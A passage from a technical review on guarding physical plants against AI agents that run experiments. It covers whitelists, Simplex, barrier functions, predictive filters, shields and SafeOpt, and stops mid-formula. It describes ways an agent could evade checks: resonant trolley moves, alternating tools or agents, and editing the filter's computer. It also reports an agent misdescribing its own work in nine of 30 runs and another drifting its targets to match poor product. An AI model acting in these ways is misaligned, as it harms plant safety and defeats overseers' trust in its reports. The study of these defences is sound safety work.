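Suppose the load must stay within 3 cm of the centre and the whitelist allows trolley positions from −1 to 1 cm. If the load hangs still and the trolley moves from 0 to 1 cm, the load swings out to 1.85 cm before it settles at 1 cm. The largest allowed move, from −1 to 1 cm, takes it to 2.7 cm. A check on single calls would therefore pass every move.

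Now the agent moves the trolley back and forth at the natural frequency, so that $u=\sin\omega_nt$. Once the swing has become regular, it has the form $y=-a\cos\omega_nt$. Substituting this into the equation gives $a\omega_n^2\cos\omega_nt$ for the first term and $-a\omega_n^2\cos\omega_nt$ for the third, which cancel. Only the damping term remains to balance the input:

$$2\zeta\omega_n\cdot a\omega_n\sin\omega_nt=\omega_n^2\sin\omega_nt\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{1}{2\zeta}=10.$$

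A movement of ±1 cm therefore grows into a swing of about ±10 cm, because each push adds energy to a load already moving the same way. Starting from rest, the swing reaches about $10(1-e^{-2\pi\zeta n})$ centimetres after $n$ cycles. That is 2.7 cm after one cycle and 4.7 cm after two, so the load exceeds the 3 cm limit during the second cycle. If the trolley jumps between its end positions instead of moving smoothly, the swing can approach 12.7 cm, the most that any sequence of trolley movements within ±1 cm can produce.

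A minimum wait between moves prevents this growth. The swing left over from a move shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\zeta\omega_nt}$, so it falls to a tenth after

$$W=\frac{\ln 10}{\zeta\omega_n}\approx46\text{ seconds}.$$

If each move is at most 1 cm and at least $W$ seconds pass between moves, the leftover swings form a shrinking series. For a load that starts at rest at the centre,

$$|y|\le1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\,(1+0.1+0.01+\dots)\approx2.1\text{ cm}.$$

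The whitelist entry needs three conditions: positions within ±1 cm, moves of at most 1 cm, and at least 46 seconds between moves. With all three in place, the load stays within its limit however many moves the agent makes.

This rule also blocks the back-and-forth signal that would best reveal the damping. An entry could allow that signal separately at a tenth of the size, since a trolley movement of ±0.1 cm produces a swing of only ±1 cm. If engineers know that the damping ratio is at least 0.05 but do not know the natural frequency, they can restrict the trolley to ±0.23 cm. The load then stays within 3 cm for every possible sequence, but the probes reveal less.

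The software that enforces the wait has to keep a shared record of every command that reaches an actuator. Otherwise, an agent could alternate between a setpoint tool and a probe tool, or two agents could take turns, and commands could arrive too close together even though each tool or agent appeared to respect the wait. Engineers also have to recalculate the wait after retuning the controller, because feedback can change both the damping and the natural frequency. Travel and duty-cycle limits do not replace the wait, since a few small trolley moves can satisfy both limits while the swing grows.

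### What existing designs restrict

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, limit each agent to one measured quantity by giving every feedback loop its own language-model operator. When the operators' requests conflict, fixed priority logic decides, using devices such as a selector that passes on the largest or smallest request. If one operator requested 30% ventilation to keep a barn warm and another requested 60% to remove moisture, a maximum selector would choose 60%, regardless of the reasoning in the models' outputs.

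Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on a dairy barn's ventilation over a four-day scenario, with a small language model that ran offline and made decisions every five minutes. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), which checks an agent's actions in simulation before they reach a simulated distillation column, notes that the barn test is a single case study. The priority logic makes the choice between requests predictable, but the chosen request can still be wrong. For example, a maximum selector will pass on a mistaken request for 100% ventilation unless another limit stops it. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried a version in which a language model coordinated the operators. Fixed rules are safer for that role, because engineers can check in advance how the rules will settle every conflict.

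Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, let agents design and retune controllers for machines that unwind a continuous sheet, process it and wind it up again. Every proposed retuning must pass three tests in a simulator:

- The motor commands stay within their permitted range and rate.
- Control performance improves.
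- The worst tracking error stays within a tolerance when the model's parameters vary.

The agents' simulator was deliberately inaccurate, with friction a third too low. The typical error in the sheet's tension still fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons after two rounds of retuning. In a second test, with a changing speed, it fell from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons after three rounds. The production line in these tests was also simulated, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system, and tests on hardware remain future work. The framework archives settings that have worked, and Li and colleagues list preparation for automatic rollback among its advantages, but they report no test of a rollback.

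Their filter suits retuning better than probing. A probe deliberately moves the plant away from its target, so a rule that requires better performance would reject most useful experiments. A filter for probes needs a different rule, such as a limit on how far performance can temporarily drop.

*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) gives its agent much more freedom, but the agent works only on recorded data. It builds mathematical models of physical systems and may write and run code, search the web, install software and start helper agents. Separate software executes its commands, prevents it from accessing the test data and limits each round to 60 language model responses, 3,600 seconds and 10 US dollars.

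In tests, the agent built models using data from a mobile robot, a rotating disc with dry friction and a laboratory fermenter. It ran five times on each system with a description of the equipment and five times without. All 30 runs produced valid models, and none reached a limit. The most any run used was 52 turns, 2,242 seconds and $3.38.

These limits restrict how much computing the agent uses, but not how much it disturbs the physical system. An agent with access to the tank's heater could set it to full power in one turn, within a second and for less than a cent. It could also make 50 setpoint moves and stay within its 60 turns. ASPIRE's tests put no plant at risk because the agent worked only with recordings. An agent that runs live experiments needs a separate budget in physical units, such as degrees, kilowatt-hours or valve movements.

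The ASPIRE results also support separate permissions for fitting a model and for using it to control a plant. When the agent had no description of the rotating disc, its recommended models predicted the test data about as well as models built with a description. But all five models built without it wrongly predicted that, at some angles, the disc would accelerate away from its resting position with no voltage applied. In one fermenter model, a parameter that the agent reported as fitted to the data was equal to an upper bound it had set to keep the calculation stable. Such errors are harmless until a controller uses the model, when they could cause it to act wrongly.

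Outside software should keep the logs too. In nine of the 30 runs, the agent's account of how it had arrived at its recommended model differed in some way from what it had done. Derner and colleagues could detect this because their software had recorded every command.

The agent's web access and freedom to install software would be much riskier if it also had live plant tools, because manipulated text or code would have more ways to reach the equipment. One solution is to let an agent with broad tools analyse copies of the data while a second agent, limited to a short whitelist of operations, runs the plant. Only a model or proposal in a fixed format should pass between them, and it should be checked first.

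### Would a short list block the right response to a fault?

Engineers write a whitelist before they know every way the plant can fail, so a narrow list may leave out the one operation that would save the plant. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues explain that conventional methods respond reliably to faults that designers anticipated, but no ready-made recovery exists for other faults. Language models might help with those faults by combining information from diagrams, procedures and operating limits. Vyas and colleagues advise against using them where existing rules cover the faults or where the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

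In the simulated reactor tests in *From Detection to Action*, deposits gradually reduced the cooling system's ability to remove heat. The cooling valve opened towards its limit, but the temperature kept rising and passed the safety threshold. Reducing the flow of reactants succeeded, lowering both the heat and the output. A whitelist that contained only the temperature setpoint would have blocked this, but the three setpoints the agent could change, for temperature, liquid level and inflow, were enough to allow it.

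The small models GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 runs, respectively, across three types of reactor fault. They differed most when the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten of those runs, usually after about two corrections, while GPT-4o-mini recovered in four. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the model used up its five retries and the fixed fallback took over, even if the plant kept running.

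Vyas and colleagues' tests on a simulated mixing plant provide evidence for narrower lists of permitted operations. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. Neither model left out an actuator it needed, but when the main pump was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly switched on that pump as well as the correct equipment. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong, and only five of the ten runs succeeded. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the agent to the actuators that its chosen recovery plan requires. This would have prevented the extra activations, but not GPT-4o-mini's four failures after a sensor fault, when it chose an unsuitable plan.

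A fixed list can also leave the agent considerable room to plan. Vyas and Mercangöz generated 180 random maps of operating states, each with a set of permitted transitions, and asked language models to find a route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections. The maps contained no physical dynamics, so the result shows only that the models could plan within a list of permitted transitions.

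None of these tests involved an unforeseen fault. In the reactor and mixing tests, monitoring software identified the fault for the agent, and the simulator already contained a model of it. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator cannot check a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. A wider list of allowed operations would be most useful for such faults, but the checks are least reliable there, which is a strong reason not to give the agent open-ended powers in an emergency.

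A better compromise is a whitelist that changes with the plant's condition. When monitoring software detects a fault, it could disable probes, retuning and controller replacement, and enable emergency operations such as reducing the feed or cutting the heat. Engineers would need to test these operations in advance, since even a shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong state, as it was at Chernobyl. If none of them is enough, the agent can propose an unlisted operation to a human operator while the backup controller controls the plant. The operator can then approve it for a single use without adding it to the whitelist.

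## How can each probe be checked before it reaches the plant?

A whitelist sets fixed ranges, so each range has to be safe in every state in which the agent may use it. A safety filter can allow larger probes because it checks each one against the plant's present state. The agent only proposes an action, and the filter, a simpler mechanism that engineers trust, either admits or replaces it.

### From Simplex to shielding

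Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s and called it Simplex. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast but unverifiable program sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower, proven program sorts the list instead.

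Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether a simple backup controller could still stabilise the plant afterwards, which is easier. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is much more complex than its secondary one. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

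Sha sets three conditions for such a system: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers assume possible. An AI agent that can edit files on the filter's computer breaks the first condition, however good the filter is.

Designers also have to know which states the backup controller can recover the system from. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the states from which recovery is guaranteed and use them to decide when to switch controllers. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on a US Air Force research programme, extends Simplex to several recovery actions, a wider approach that aerospace engineers call runtime assurance.

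Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar mechanism called a shield. It checks every action during and after training. Simplex typically switches the whole plant to the backup controller, while a shield can replace a single action and then let the agent continue.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ measures how much room the plant has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter requires

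$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the input $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The plant may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. If the agent proposes $u_A$, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_A\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

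Here $U$ is the set of inputs the equipment can deliver. The filter passes a proposed input unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that does.

For the heated tank, let $x$ be the temperature above 80 °C, so that $h=6-x$ is the distance to the 86 °C alarm. The power changes every ten minutes, and the filter lets the temperature use up at most a quarter of the remaining distance in that time. Half of $x$ remains after ten minutes, and each extra kilowatt adds up to 1.5 °C if the gain is at most 3 °C per kilowatt. The condition is then

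$$6-(0.5x+1.5u)\ge\tfrac34(6-x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u\le1+\frac{x}{6}.$$

At 80 °C, the filter reduces the proposed power from 2 kW to 1 kW. The power limit rises slightly as the tank warms, because a warmer tank needs more power to hold its temperature. Even with the highest gain, the temperature approaches 86 °C without reaching it.

This calculation ignores heat stored in the heating element, so $h$ overstates the remaining safety margin. Designers need a function that accounts for everything the plant will do after the heater switches off. Finding one is usually the hard part, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the plant model is.

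A filter that alters probes can spoil the data. Suppose the tank's true gain is 2 °C per kilowatt and the agent alternates between 2 and 4 kW. Both powers exceed the limit, so the filter replaces them, and the heater settles at a constant 1.5 kW with the tank at 83 °C. The input no longer varies, so the experiment loses persistent excitation. If the agent recorded the powers it had proposed, which average 3 kW, it would estimate a gain of 1 °C per kilowatt, half the true value. The agent therefore needs to know which input the plant received. In an experiment, it is often better for the filter to refuse a probe than to shrink it.

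### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter avoids the need for a ready-made barrier function by searching for a safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, admit an input only if the plant can still reach a small region where a known controller keeps it safe indefinitely. They call this region the terminal safe set, $S_T$. With perfect knowledge of the plant, the filter solves

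$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_A-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S_T,$$

where $f$ is the plant model, $X$ contains the states that respect the limits, and $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. It then acts as follows:

1. If a plan exists, the filter applies the first input and stores the rest. When the agent's proposal is safe, that first input is the proposal itself.
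2. If no plan exists, the filter continues with the stored one, which still leads to the terminal set.
3. Once the stored plan runs out, the plant is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

Once the first successful search has found a complete route to safety, the plant stays safe because each later step either follows what remains of that route or replaces it with another complete one.

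For the tank, let the terminal set be 78 to 82 °C with the extra heat off. Starting from 80 °C, the filter would allow 3 kW for ten minutes, because the temperature would reach at most 84.5 °C and then fall once the heat went off. If the agent then proposed another ten minutes at 3 kW, the predicted temperature would reach 86.75 °C, so the filter would cut the power to just under 2.5 kW. The barrier function above would have limited the first pulse to 1 kW. A predictive filter can therefore permit a short, strong probe that would be unsafe if it continued.

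Real models contain errors, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits further into the plan. The tightening after $i$ steps is

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^i}}{1-\sqrt\rho},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets its size, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback corrects a deviation. With their example values of $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, the filter removes 2% of each limit one step ahead and about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. It also keeps its plans in regions where the model is sufficiently certain.

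Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that their method keeps the plant within every limit at all times with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the terminal set is safe, that feedback can correct small deviations from any plan, and that the first search succeeds. It also assumes that bounds on the model's error hold at all times with the chosen probability, and that the permitted error is small enough for the tightening. Their theorem establishes that such an error size exists but doesn't give its value. They suggest finding it by repeated simulation, which is weaker evidence than the proof.

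In their simulated test, a learning agent had to swing a pendulum from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. It succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, with no violations, while the same learning method broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou's gatekeeper method combines a similar check with a cap on the cost of each experiment.

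### Shields backed by a proof

Both methods above do some of their safety reasoning during operation. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, prove safety beforehand with a computer-checked proof of the form

$$\text{Init}\rightarrow[(\text{Ctrl};\text{Plant})^*]\,\text{Safe}.$$

The proof shows that if the initial conditions hold, the plant stays safe however many times a controller acts and the plant responds. "Ctrl" describes a set of permitted actions, so an agent can optimise within it and the proof still applies.

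A train that must stop before position $e$ shows how a proof becomes a filter. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and can brake at a rate $B$ or accelerate at a rate $A$. At most $T$ seconds pass before the next decision. Braking is always allowed, but acceleration is allowed only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after $T$ seconds of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. During operation, the shield only has to evaluate this inequality.

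Fulton and Platzer add a second monitor that checks whether the plant behaved as the model allows. If it did not, the proof no longer applies, and the method lets the agent take unverified actions while it tries to return to states that the model describes. In a chemical plant, it would be safer to end the experiment and start a backup controller that tolerates larger model errors.

A fixed proof has to assume the weakest brakes the train might have. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves safety for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities, then tightens the bounds as measurements arrive. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes slow the train by at least 0.7 m/s². A train travelling at 20 m/s must then start braking at least 286 m before the stopping point. If measurements raise the bound to 0.9 m/s², it needs only 222 m, so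 the shield lets it travel 64 m further before braking.

The shield must allow for measurement noise without giving the agent a chance to pick favourable readings. If each reading has a standard error $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent readings needs a margin of

$$\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong and $z_\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With an error of 0.1 m/s² and a failure probability of one in a million, a single reading needs a margin of 0.48 m/s², but a hundred need only 0.05. Each new bound based on noisy measurements uses up part of a total failure probability. The agent may choose how to spend this safety budget and which readings to combine, but it must choose before it sees their values. It also cannot use the same reading again in a later control cycle.

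Feng and colleagues prove that every state remains safe with probability at least one minus the budget. The guarantee requires a safe start with correct initial bounds, a plant that follows the model's equations, measurement noise of the specified kind, and unknown quantities that stay constant over time. The last requirement is a serious limitation for re-identification, because the shield never loosens a bound. If it had set the lower bound on braking at 0.9 m/s² and the brakes later wore down to 0.8, it would still use 0.9.

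In simulated tests, the adaptive shield recovered much of the performance that a fixed shield had sacrificed:

| Task | No shield: score (crashes in training) | Fixed shield: score | Adaptive shield: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 (111) | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Trains on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 (103) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Trains on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 (94) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
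| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 (326) | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 (987) | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The scores and crash counts are averages over three runs. Neither shield allowed a crash. The river task comes closest to deliberate probing. The robot did not know where the bridge was and could see it only from nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. Under the fixed shield, it could not use what it saw to widen its permitted actions, and it never learned to cross.

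Writing such a shield takes expertise. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

### A language model behind a simulation gate

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, published in July 2026, Christian Rosenthal filtered the output of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that supervised a simulated distillation column separating two liquids. Every five minutes, the model proposed purity setpoints for the top and bottom products, and a conventional controller adjusted the column to meet them. The model ran no identification experiments.

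Before each change, the gate copied the column's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets. It then checked the simulation against nine constraints, which covered product purity, liquid levels, actuator ranges, and whether compositions and flows were physically possible. If the simulation violated any constraint, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted. If it had not yet accepted any targets, the run ended.

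Rosenthal compared four arrangements. One used standard PID feedback controllers, and another used model predictive control (MPC), which plans its moves with a linear model of the plant. The other two added the agent on top of the MPC controller, either with or without the gate. At the normal operating point, the total deviation from the purity targets over an hour, in mole-fraction minutes, was:

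| Disturbance | PID | MPC | Agent, no gate | Agent with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow rises 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | Similar to no gate |
| Feed flow falls 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| Feed composition rises 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Feed composition falls 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

Rosenthal compared the ungated agent with MPC in two tasks away from the normal operating point. When the column had to reach its targets from a poor starting state, the agent's 95th-percentile error was 59, compared with 162 for MPC. When the column started on target and had to withstand disturbances, the agent's error was 3.9, compared with 0.38 for MPC. The agent's figures are medians of ten runs. An agent can therefore outperform MPC in one task and do worse than it in another, even with the same equipment and limits.

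The gate helped most clearly at an operating point where, in six of ten runs without it, the agent responded to a drop in product quality by changing the target to match the poorer product. The gate reduced the median error from 6.4 to 0.49 and the 95th-percentile error (practically the worst of only ten runs) from 11.5 to 0.77. Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt, without the gate, stopped the behaviour in all ten runs and reduced the median error to 0.13. The gate limited the damage from this mistake, but engineers could have prevented it more effectively once they understood it.

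The larger evaluation covered 250 runs, including 50 without the gate for comparison. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the specified top purity, 99%, was also the highest that the gate allowed. After a disturbance, the conventional controller settled slightly above 99%, so the simulation broke the limit even when the agent had proposed the correct target. At one operating point, this ended all 50 runs at the first decision. A target of 98.9% would have left enough room for the overshoots that Rosenthal measured, and he recommends such a change but did not test it.

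Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 interventions by their effect:

- 318 replaced a harmful target with the specification.
- 221 replaced the specification with itself, which changed nothing.
- 51 ended the run because there was no accepted target to fall back on.

At least 263 of the 318 harmful proposals must be among the 534 interventions caused by the purity limit, because only 56 interventions had another cause and one of those ended a run. In these cases, the gate stopped a bad proposal for a reason that would also have stopped a good one. Under three of the disturbances in the table, the gate blocked 11 of the agent's 12 decisions in every run and held the column at its specification. The lower errors there show the benefit of overruling this agent, but they are only weak evidence that the gate can distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

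### How a filter can fail

The gate's simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the experiment did not test the gate with a wrong model, which real filters always have. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. For example, a filter that assumed a gain of 2 for the tank would allow a ten-minute pulse of 5 kW from 80 °C, because it would predict a peak of 85 °C. If the gain were actually 3, the tank would reach 87.5 °C.

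This problem is worse for probes than for ordinary commands, because probes are used to learn about behaviour that the model may have wrong. The filter should therefore allow for every parameter value that still fits the data, as Naveed and colleagues' planner does. This keeps early probes small and lets later ones grow as the range of values narrows. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method adds a second optimisation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. It does this by softening the limits, so it suits a limit that the plant may briefly violate, such as one on product purity, better than one that protects against an explosion.

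A fault can also stop the backup controller from working. If the tank's heater relay sticks closed, a plan that ends with "switch off the heat" will fail. Designers need to include such faults in the filter's model or provide a separate way to cut the power.

Sensor faults can make a filter fail even if its model is perfect. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the plant's entire state, and Feng and colleagues assume random noise of a known kind, which excludes a broken sensor. If the tank's thermometer stuck at 80 °C, the predictive filter would allow one 3 kW pulse after another because each would seem to start from 80 °C. With a gain of 3, the temperature would approach 89 °C, just below the 90 °C at which the separate thermostat cuts the power. A monitor that compares predictions with readings would catch this fault after the first pulse, which should have warmed the tank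 by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A dead heater would produce the same mismatch, but either fault is a reason to stop the experiment.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that existing learning methods with formal guarantees work only with hand-built descriptions of the plant's state. If software has to produce such a description from camera images or other complex sensor data, a proof about the controller does not cover mistakes in that step.

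Delay has a similar effect to a faulty sensor. If the tank's thermometer showed each temperature ten minutes late, it would still read 80 °C after the first 3 kW pulse. The filter would then allow a second pulse, heating the tank to as much as 86.75 °C. The filter's computing time also adds delay. The train's acceleration rule is valid only if the next decision comes within $T$ seconds, and at 20 m/s each second of delay uses another 20 m of track. A timer outside the filter should therefore start the stored plan if the filter doesn't respond in time.

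Harm that builds up slowly can pass every check. When Rosenthal's agent began to follow the falling product quality, the 30-minute simulation of each early proposal was stable and satisfied all nine constraints. The damage came from the sequence of later targets, which the gate did not simulate. When the gate blocked a proposal, it substituted the last target it had accepted, but by then that target had drifted too. In the runs Rosenthal checked, the column did not return to its specification within the hour, with or without the gate.

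A longer simulation would help only if it also predicted the agent's future proposals. Requiring a route to a terminal safe set can keep the plant within its hard limits without such predictions, but the plant could still make poor product or wear gradually within those limits. To guard against these problems, the gate needs a fixed reference, such as the operators' original specification, and a running total of the harm so far.

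### Does a filter stop the agent from learning well?

An agent that learns behind a filter might never find the best way to run the plant, or might come to depend on the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss of performance is avoidable under ideal conditions. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which substitutes a safe action for any that could take the plant out of the largest possible safe set and leaves all others unchanged. The agent can still achieve anything a safe agent could, so the filter doesn't lower the best performance that can be reached safely.

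The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that the plant's behaviour and the rewards do not change, and that the rewards are bounded. The assumption of fixed behaviour fails when an agent has to re-identify a changing plant. The theorem covers the agent's eventual performance but not how long learning takes. Engineers who need a probe to learn the plant's dynamics are also unlikely to know its largest safe set. The fixed shield in Feng and colleagues' river task shows how much a stricter filter can reduce performance.

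Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each action followed by a braking manoeuvre, and allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, although fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. Agents trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one.

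The proof requires the same filter to remain in place after training. An agent behind a perfect filter has no reason to learn which actions are dangerous, because the filter stops them before they cause harm. The agent could propose full heater power at every step and still perform perfectly, until somebody switched the filter off or a faulty sensor gave the filter wrong readings. Earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues also found that agents unaware of the filter can keep triggering it, which makes the plant oscillate even when the filter is working.

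A small penalty during training each time the filter intervenes would discourage this dependence. Under the theorem's assumptions, the penalty would not lower the best achievable score, because an agent can always avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have substituted.

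## Can the range of permitted probes grow with a guarantee?

A filter that accounts for every gain still consistent with the data can permit larger probes as evidence accumulates, but its guarantee then depends on the statistics as well as the control design.

### Raising the tank's limit

Suppose the true gain is 1.2 °C per kilowatt, but nobody knows this. The tank settles at 80 °C without extra heat and sets off the alarm at 86 °C, so the gain multiplied by the extra power must not exceed 6 °C. With a worst-case gain of 3 °C per kilowatt, the first step may be at most 2 kW.

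The agent applies 2 kW, waits for the temperature to settle and takes 25 readings. If the baseline is known to be exactly 80 °C and the readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the standard error of the estimated gain is

$$\frac{0.5}{2\sqrt{25}}=0.05.$$

The readings should average about 82.4 °C, which gives an estimate of 1.2. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3, which raises the limit to 6/1.3, or about 4.6 kW. Another 25 readings at that power would raise it to about 4.8 kW, still below the true limit of 5 kW.

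With a range of two standard errors, there is about a 1 in 44 chance that the true gain lies above it. Reducing this chance to one in a million takes 4.75 standard errors, which lowers the limit only from 4.6 to 4.2 kW. The wider range protects against bad luck in the readings, but it doesn't help much if the assumptions behind the standard error are wrong.

An unmeasured disturbance can invalidate the calculation. Suppose slightly colder feed cools the tank by 0.4 °C during the test, less than the typical error of a single reading. The readings then average 82.0 °C and the estimated gain is 1.0. Using the upper end of the range, 1.1, the calculation permits 5.45 kW. When the feed returns to normal, that power heats the tank to 86.5 °C. Taking more readings would make the error worse by narrowing the range around the wrong gain. A better experiment switches the heater between 0 and 2 kW several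 times and compares the temperatures at the two powers. With the readings split between them, the standard error doubles to 0.1 and the new limit is 4.3 kW.

Errors can also be correlated. If the agent takes all 25 readings within a minute, they may share almost the same error. In the extreme case, they give no more information than one reading, so the standard error is 0.25 and the limit should be about 3.5 kW. An agent that assumed independent errors would then set an unsafe limit about 1 time in 3, instead of 1 in 44.

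The gain can also change after a good test. If staff clean the heating element and the gain rises to 2, the permitted 4.6 kW heats the tank to 89.2 °C.

### How SafeOpt expands a safe region

The tank's response is a straight line with one unknown slope, but engineers often don't know the shape of a response. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for this case. In controller tuning, for example, each setting $x$ has an unknown performance $f(x)$, and running the plant with that setting gives a noisy measurement of $f(x)$. A setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$.

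SafeOpt must start with at least one setting known to be safe. It models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Given the measurements so far, the process gives a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting $x$. The standard deviation is small near settings the algorithm has tested and grows with distance from them. The kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at any two settings are correlated, determines how quickly it grows.

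The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ from $\mu(x)\pm\beta\sigma(x)$, and keeps the tightest bounds found so far.
2. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe region if some setting $x$ already in the region satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between the settings and $L$ is the steepest slope that $f$ can have.
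3. Within the safe region, it finds the settings that might be the best, and those where a good result could make a new setting safe.
4. It tests whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds.

The user can stop the search when none of these gaps is wider than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The second step assumes less than the tank calculation did, so the region grows more slowly. Let $f$ be the tank's distance from the alarm, with $L=3$ and $h=0$, and suppose each test determines the temperature to within 0.2 °C. At 2 kW the tank is 3.6 °C below the alarm, of which 3.4 °C is certain, so the limit can rise by 3.4/3, or about 1.1 kW, to 3.1 kW. Further tests at each new limit raise it to 3.8, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.6 kW. The straight-line calculation reached 4.6 kW after one test, but it would have been unsafe if the heater became more effective at high power.

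Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe. After a bounded number of tests, its recommended setting is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could reach by expanding the region this way. The proof requires a function that doesn't change over time, bounded noise, a correct $L$ and a bound on the function's smoothness. They evaluated SafeOpt on synthetic data, movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation therapy.

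### The smoothness constant that users rarely know

The multiplier $\beta$ determines how wide the bounds are, so the safety guarantee depends on it. In Sui and colleagues' theorem, the square of $\beta$ includes the term $300\,\gamma\ln^3(t/\delta)$, where $t$ counts the tests, $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability, and $\gamma$ measures how much the tests can reveal about the function. Even if $\gamma$ is 1, ten tests with $\delta$ set to 1% make $\beta$ larger than 300. With bounds that wide, the safe region might never grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone without needing $L$, and used $\beta=2$ instead of the theorem's value.

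Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb such as 2, 3 or 4. To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a computer-generated function whose properties they knew. They compared the rule of thumb with a newer, tighter formula that keeps the proof valid:

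$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(I+K_t/\lambda)}{\delta}\right)}.$$

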